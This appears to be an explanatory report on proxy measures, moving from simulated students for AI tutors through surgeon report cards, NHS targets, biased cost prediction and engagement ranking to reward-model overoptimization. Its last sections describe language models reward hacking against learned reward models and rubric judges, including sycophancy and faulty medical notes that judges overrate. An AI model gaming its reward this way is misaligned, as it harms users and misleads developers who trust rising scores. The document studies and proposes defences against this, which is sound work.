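### Do simulated students make real learners' mistakes?

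Developers who train a tutor on a simulated student's solve rate need the simulation to make the mistakes a real learner would. For subtraction, BUGGY could do this by running a chosen bug. This is harder to do with a general language model, because its training has made it good at giving right answers. When asked to play a weak student, it may solve problems that are too hard for that student, or exaggerate the weakness and fail easy ones.

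*StudentSim* reviews recent research that found simulated students differ from real ones in how often they solve problems and in the types of error they make. Teachers in a 2025 study found simulated students too attentive, too articulate and inconsistent from one message to the next. A tutor trained on simulated students may learn to respond to mistakes that real learners seldom make.

Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Illinois tried to solve this in *StudentSim* in September 2026 by training a small language model on real learners' records. They first trained it on many learners in one subject, so that it picked up common mistakes, and then trained a separate copy on each individual's work. In mathematics, for example, they used 23,400 records from 200 students for the first stage and 153 records from each of 15 students for the second.

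They tested the simulators for fidelity and responsiveness. Fidelity measures how closely a simulator's answers match the learner's own. In chess, this is how often the simulator picks the move the player made. In mathematics, it is how often the simulator picks the student's answer from four options, and in English writing, it depends on how many errors of each broad type an essay contains. Responsiveness measures how often the simulator corrects a mistake after reading a tutor's guidance. The researchers compared their simulators with GPT-5.4, a commercial language model instructed to play the same learners.

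| Subject | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Fidelity, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.232 | 0.515 | 0.719 | 0.907 |
| English writing | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.595 | 0.642 |
| Mathematics | 0.612 | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.918 |

The mathematics result is weaker than it looks, because a program that always chose the right answer would beat both simulators. Real students had answered 70.6 percent of the test questions correctly, so that program would have a fidelity of 0.706 without reproducing a single mistake. A developer who wants realistic errors needs to know how often a simulator predicts the student's answer when that answer is wrong, and a score that combines right and wrong answers can hide this.

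In chess, the comparison with GPT-5.4 is uneven because only the trained simulator received a list of likely moves from Maia2, a program that predicts human play. A fairer comparison is with Maia2 itself, which had a fidelity of 0.454, against 0.515 for the trained simulator. This improvement is smaller than the one over GPT-5.4 but still worthwhile, since Maia2 uses only a player's rating and *StudentSim* can capture differences between players with similar ratings.

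The responsiveness scores do not measure how real learners react to teaching. In chess and mathematics, the researchers had a language model write guidance for mistakes already recorded, so the learners never saw it. They trained the simulator to give the correct answer after reading the guidance. In English writing, the target was the teacher's correction. A simulator that learned from every explanation would get a perfect score, although real learners can practise a skill ten times without mastering it. The researchers acknowledge that studies with real students are needed to establish how closely the simulators match what learners do after receiving help.

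#### A simulator as the source of a tutor's reward

Eight competitive chess players preferred a tutor trained with a simulator of this kind to one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. During training, the tutor explained a player's mistake, the simulator chose a new move, and the reward depended on how much better that move was. The raters found no seriously misleading error in 90.5 percent of the explanations by the tutor trained with *StudentSim*, compared with 71.6 percent for the one trained with GPT-5.4 and 75.7 percent for a tutor without this training. The *StudentSim* tutor also scored 3.93 out of 5 for personalisation, well above the other two.

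The two extra scores in its reward may explain more of this lead than realistic mistakes do. The simulator played the best move 99.6 percent of the time when a tutor corrected the mistake directly, but only 76.5 percent of the time when the tutor asked guiding questions. A reward based only on the move would therefore favour giving the answer away. The researchers counteracted this by multiplying the reward by

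exp(−2(1 − p))

where p is the estimated probability that the explanation used guiding questions. This factor is 1 for an explanation that clearly did and about 0.14 for one that clearly did not. Suppose a corrected move earns 0.76 points, the reward for an improvement worth about five pawns, and a failed attempt earns nothing. Guiding questions then earn 0.58 points on average, and giving the answer earns 0.10.

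The reward with GPT-5.4 as the student had no extra factor for guiding questions. GPT-5.4 found the best move 96.5 percent of the time after a direct correction and 51.7 percent of the time after guiding questions, so giving the answer earned almost twice as much reward. The raters judged personalisation for a student who preferred guiding questions, the style that the extra factor rewarded. The *StudentSim* reward also penalised false statements about the board, which probably explains much of its advantage in accuracy.

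The researchers would have to train one tutor with each simulator, and apply the same extra factors to both, to measure how much the realistic mistakes contributed. The raters judged only the tutors' explanations. A transfer test in which human players faced new positions on their own would show whether better-rated explanations led to better play.

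## How has the same pressure been studied outside education?

Medicine offers some of the best evidence on what happens to people whom a success metric leaves out, because patients are easier to follow than students. A college usually loses track of students who leave, but a patient whom a surgeon turns away will probably appear in another hospital's records or in the official count of deaths. Researchers have also compared measures with the goals they stand for in social media, management and the training of language models.

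### Report cards for heart surgeons

In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked heart arteries. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both hospital and surgeon rates in November of that year. The states adjusted the rates for patients' recorded illnesses so that hospitals would not look bad for treating sicker people, but a surgeon who examines a patient learns things that the records leave out.

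Suppose 100 patients look equally ill on paper, but the surgeon can see that 20 of them are frail. The operation kills 1 percent of the sturdier patients and 10 percent of the frail ones. Without it, 20 percent of the frail patients would die. If the surgeon operates on everyone, 2.8 patients die on average, a death rate of 2.8 percent. If the surgeon turns away 10 frail patients, 1.8 of the other 90 die and the published rate drops to 2 percent. But 2 of the 10 turned away also die, so total deaths rise to 3.8.

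Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this pattern in the records of Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans, from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states for about 970,000 bypass patients and 1.77 million heart attack patients. Surgeons can choose who appears in the bypass records but not in the heart attack records, so the heart attack records included people who might have benefited from surgery but did not get it.

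Under the report cards, the one-year death rate among bypass patients fell by about one percentage point relative to other states. But these patients had also needed about 4 to 5 percent less hospital care in the year before admission, which suggests that surgeons were choosing healthier people. Heart attack patients showed no such shift.

In the heart attack records, bypass surgery became more common only among people who had not been in hospital the year before, and they gained little from it. Among those who had been in hospital, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, and one of two estimates also showed more deaths. Report cards could not show any of this, because a patient who never has bypass surgery cannot raise its death rate.

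Dranove and colleagues do not conclude that all report cards are harmful. Their data cover at most the first four years of the report cards. They also found that severely ill patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may suit them better. They suggest publishing results for everyone with a given illness instead of everyone who has a given operation, so that a hospital would gain nothing by refusing to operate.

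Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, reached a more favourable view using New York's clinical records for 1991 to 1999. Hospitals that the state flagged for high mortality lost about five bypass patients a month in the following year, roughly a tenth of the average hospital's volume. They lost only low-risk patients and operated on as many high-risk patients as before. Their risk-adjusted mortality fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 3.8 percent before the flag.

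Both sets of findings could be right. Cutler and colleagues compared hospitals within New York, so they would not have detected surgeons becoming more cautious across the whole state. Their records also cover only people who had the operation. Some of the improvement may be chance, since a hospital the state flagged after an unlucky period would probably have done better anyway.

Statewide death rates don't settle the matter either. In *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) cite a fall in New York's risk-adjusted mortality from 4.17 percent in 1989 to 2.45 percent in 1992. But Cutler and colleagues mention a study that found no significant difference between New York's decline from 1990 to 1992 and the decline in Massachusetts, which had no report cards at the time.

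Surgeons have described this pressure in surveys. In one cited by Dranove and colleagues, 63 percent of heart surgeons said report cards led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. In another cited by Leivaditis and colleagues, 66 percent of New York's heart surgeons said they would be less willing to do a high-risk bypass than an equally risky repair of a torn aorta, for which the state published no results.

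Some authorities now exclude from their published figures patients whose heart attack has caused cardiogenic shock, a condition in which the heart cannot pump enough blood. Leivaditis and colleagues report that doctors then became less inclined to avoid risk, though some high-risk patients may still go without treatment. In Texas schools, exemptions had the opposite effect, because they gave schools a reason to reclassify weak pupils. The medical exemption removes a reason to refuse treatment, but the figures no longer show how well hospitals treat these patients.

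*Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) reports that reviews suggest publishing results mostly improves outcomes and may reduce deaths, but the studies vary too widely to give much confidence in this. One later analysis of cardiac report cards found that the best surgeons can become so busy that high-risk patients end up with weaker ones.

### Waiting-time targets in England

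From 2001, the Department of Health gave each organisation in England's National Health Service a yearly star rating, based largely on a few key targets. Managers whose organisations did badly faced public embarrassment and a greater risk of losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006) call this system "targets and terror" in *What's Measured Is What Matters*. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland are a useful comparison because they had no such ratings.

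Reported waiting times in England fell sharply. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments dropped from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004. In March 2003, almost nobody on waiting lists for planned hospital admission in England had waited more than a year, compared with 10 percent of patients on the lists in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland.

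The worst-performing ambulance services came much closer to their response-time target once missing it had consequences. Since 1996, services had been expected to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40 percent. After the target became part of the star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70 percent.

Some of these gains appeared only in the reported figures. An inspection found signs that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times, and some records showed a suspicious spike in responses at eight minutes. Services also defined life-threatening emergencies differently, and these made up less than 10 percent of calls in some areas and more than half in others. In 2004–05, official figures showed 96 percent of emergency patients leaving within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients in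 a survey reported doing so.

Hospitals also met targets by moving the delay elsewhere. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entry. Meanwhile, those ambulances could not answer other calls.

In the worst documented case, a major hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-ups, which the target did not cover. At least 25 patients lost their sight as a result over two years. The waiting-time figures recorded the quick first appointments but not the patients whose treatment had stopped.

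Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was real, because nobody had systematically audited the figures. When a hospital meets its targets, a minister cannot tell whether it provided good care, neglected unmeasured work or altered its data. Later opinion has been more favourable. A summary of Bevan's research from LSE, his university, quotes the health policy writer Nicholas Timmins as having "no doubt" that the system reduced waiting times. The comparison with the other three countries supports that view, but it cannot show whether the shorter waits outweighed the harm to patients the targets did not cover.

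### Predicting illness from spending

A proxy can hide failure even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. American health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that provide extra nurses and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used product that its developers had trained to predict the cost of each patient's care. Sick people usually cost more, so cost seemed a reasonable proxy for illness.

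But cost also depends on whether a patient gets treatment. Black patients have less access to care than equally ill white patients, so their care costs less. Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader, reprints the paper with its figures for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital system. Black patients averaged 1.9 active chronic illnesses and $8,442 a year in costs, while white patients averaged 1.2 and $7,540. Spending per illness was therefore about $4,400 for Black patients and $6,300 for white patients.

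The software automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. To estimate how many Black patients the software was missing, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

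An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because the software could predict cost well and still underestimate illness. It missed people who were ill but received little treatment. More data on spending would have reproduced the error.

Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers to change what the software predicted. Predicting a combination of cost and the number of active chronic conditions reduced the bias by more than four fifths on one measure. This combination is still a proxy, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

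The programme was also based on the assumption that the sickest patients would benefit most from extra care. A college using a dropout predictor makes the same kind of assumption if it expects its advisers to be most helpful to the students most likely to leave. Predicting illness or dropout more accurately does not test whether the people at highest risk benefit most from help.

### Ranking posts by engagement

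Social media companies often rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning how likely a user is to click, reply or share. These actions are easy to count, but people reply to posts that infuriate them as well as to posts they value. Suppose 10 percent of readers reply to an insulting post and 20 percent want more like it, while 4 percent reply to a useful post and 60 percent want more like it. A ranking based on replies would place the insulting post above the useful one.

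Smitha Milli and colleagues studied this pressure on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). They compared posts from users' personalised timelines, which Twitter ranked largely by engagement, with the newest posts from accounts those users followed. The users said how each post made them feel and whether they wanted to see it.

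The engagement ranking showed more angry posts and more posts hostile to the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer the political posts the ranking chose. A reply looks like a success in engagement data even if the user wishes they had never seen the post.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a ranking based on what users said they wanted. It reduced anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people less content from the other political side. Asking users avoided the mistake of counting every reply as approval, but left open whether people should see only what they ask for.

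### Managers who mistake the measure for the goal

The surgeons and hospital managers who manipulated their figures presumably knew what the figures were supposed to represent. Psychologists and accounting researchers have found that people can also forget the difference between a measure and what it represents, which is called surrogation. A manager whose job is to please customers may come to believe that the survey score is customer satisfaction, and then stop looking for unhappy customers the survey misses.

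Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler introduced the term "surrogation" in *Lost in Translation* (2012). In their experiments, people making business decisions tended to treat a measure of a strategy as if it were the strategy, even when raising the measure worked against the strategy. Paying people according to the measure made this worse.

People continued to favour the measure after the researchers removed the bonus, and even when favouring it cost them money, so greed alone cannot explain the result. Bonuses based on several measures led to less surrogation than a bonus based on one. In a 2013 experiment, Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that people were less prone to surrogation when they had helped to choose the strategy. Taking part in the discussion without having a say in the choice did not appear to help.

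Later experiments found that surrogation doesn't require a bonus. Paul Black and colleagues reported that giving managers a measure could be enough to produce it, even when the managers were told that the measure was no more important than the others. Lowering the stakes may therefore reduce deliberate manipulation without restoring people's attention to the goal.

In a 2019 study by Jeremiah Bentley, people who earned a bonus for raising a measure first distorted their decisions to raise it, then came to believe more strongly that the measure caused the result they wanted, an effect called surrogation. Bentley suggests that the stronger belief may relieve the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs. Letting people explain their decisions in writing reduced both the distortion and the surrogation.

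### Language models and learned rewards

Developers who train a language model on human preferences cannot ask people to rate every answer, so they often train a second program, called a reward model, to predict people's ratings. They then train the language model to give answers with high predicted ratings. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how this goes wrong in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023).

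The researchers needed a true reward they could consult as often as they liked, so they used one large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its outputs to serve as the proxies, then optimised answers against each proxy and checked them with the large model.

The simplest method they tested, called best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The true reward R closely followed the curve

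R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The constant α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back. For best-of-n, they calculated d from

d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

The curve is an upside-down parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing the best of 10 answers gives a true reward of 0.83. The best of 100 gives about 1.00, close to the peak, but the best of 10,000 gives only 0.81. The proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress.

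Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with log d in place of the second d in the formula. Larger reward models allowed a higher peak. Penalising the language model for moving away from its original answers did not improve the true reward at a given distance, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. The models were small by current standards, and the "true" reward was itself a program, so the experiment is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the point where people's opinion of an answer would start to fall.

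#### Finding the answers that a judge overrates

Developers now often use language-model judges that score answers against a written rubric. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) cites research documenting reward hacking against both these judges and learned reward models. The paper explains how a judge that looks accurate before training can become unsafe to train on.

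In one theoretical model of training, the probability of each answer is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose 1 percent of an AI system's medical notes contain a fault that the judge scoring them mistakenly rewards, and training multiplies the odds of such a note by 1,000. The odds rise from 1:99 to 1,000:99, so about 91 percent of the trained system's notes are faulty. Yet a doctor who checked 50 notes before training would have about a 60 percent chance of finding no faulty ones.

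The usual defence is to collect new human ratings as training proceeds and retrain the reward model between rounds. Each round takes more expert time and another training run. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead ask which answers experts should check before training starts. They prove that the resulting loss, compared with training on the true reward, is at most

½ × k × C × V

Here k is the strength of training and V is the variance of the judge's remaining errors on the sampled answers. C is the largest ratio of how often a trained model might give an answer to how often the sample includes it. In the medical example, C is at least 91 when the answers are sampled from the untrained model, because training could raise the share of faulty notes from 1 to 91 percent.

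Their method, envelope sampling, makes C as small as possible. For every reward within a chosen distance of the judge, it calculates the probability that a model trained on that reward would give a particular answer. It then samples each answer in proportion to the highest of those probabilities. In practice, a developer can first train a model on the uncorrected judge, then sample its answers, giving extra weight to the rarer ones. Experts label the sample, and the developer uses the labels to correct the judge or rewrite its rubric before the final training.

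Envelope sampling can require far fewer labels when there are many different faults. Suppose the faulty 1 percent consists of 100 equally common faults, and each expert label corrects the judge on only one. By their theorem, about 1,540 labels from envelope sampling are enough to correct every fault with 95 percent confidence, if the chosen distance is wide enough. With 7,100 labels on answers from the untrained model, there is still at least a 95 percent chance that more than half of the trained model's answers are faulty.

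Dandapanthula and colleagues report that envelope sampling reduced reward hacking in experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, while ordinary sampling did not. The theory assumes that the true reward lies within the chosen distance of the judge, but they acknowledge that developers usually cannot verify this. They also describe research by Zhang and colleagues, who say the damage occurs among the highest-scoring answers. Because the original model seldom writes such answers, Zhang and colleagues build their rubrics from examples from other sources.

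### What applies to teaching

The evidence on surgeons plausibly applies to other programmes whose staff can choose whom to accept, such as selective colleges and short courses, as the evidence from federal job training suggests. It applies less to public schools that must admit every local child, though these schools can still exclude pupils from a test. Researchers could copy the heart attack study's design by following everyone eligible for a course, including those who never enrolled.

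The problem with medical costs probably extends to any software that infers need from the use of a service. If a college trained a program to predict which students would visit its tutoring centre, the program would underestimate the needs of students who work during opening hours. The size of the error would depend on the college and could not be estimated from the medical figures, which reflect unequal access to American health care.

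England's gains are harder to generalise to education. Patients want shorter waits for their own sake, so a real fall in waiting time is already part of the goal, whereas a higher test score is valuable mainly if the pupil has learned something. The lesson from the eye clinic applies more directly, since a college judged on first-year retention could also neglect students in later years.

Surrogation seems likely among head teachers and software managers who see the same dashboard every week, but the experiments on it concerned business decisions. A college could easily test the effect of asking staff to explain in writing why they chose a remedy. This might keep their attention on learning, and would also create a record of why they thought each student was struggling.

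The results on language models apply most directly to AI tutors, because developers train these tutors with the same methods. A tutor's teaching quality could start to fall while its rubric score was still rising, though when this happened would depend on the rubric, the model and the learners. Teachers who check a rubric should therefore read lessons from a tutor that has already trained on it, since the tutor may rarely make the mistakes that the rubric rewards before that training.
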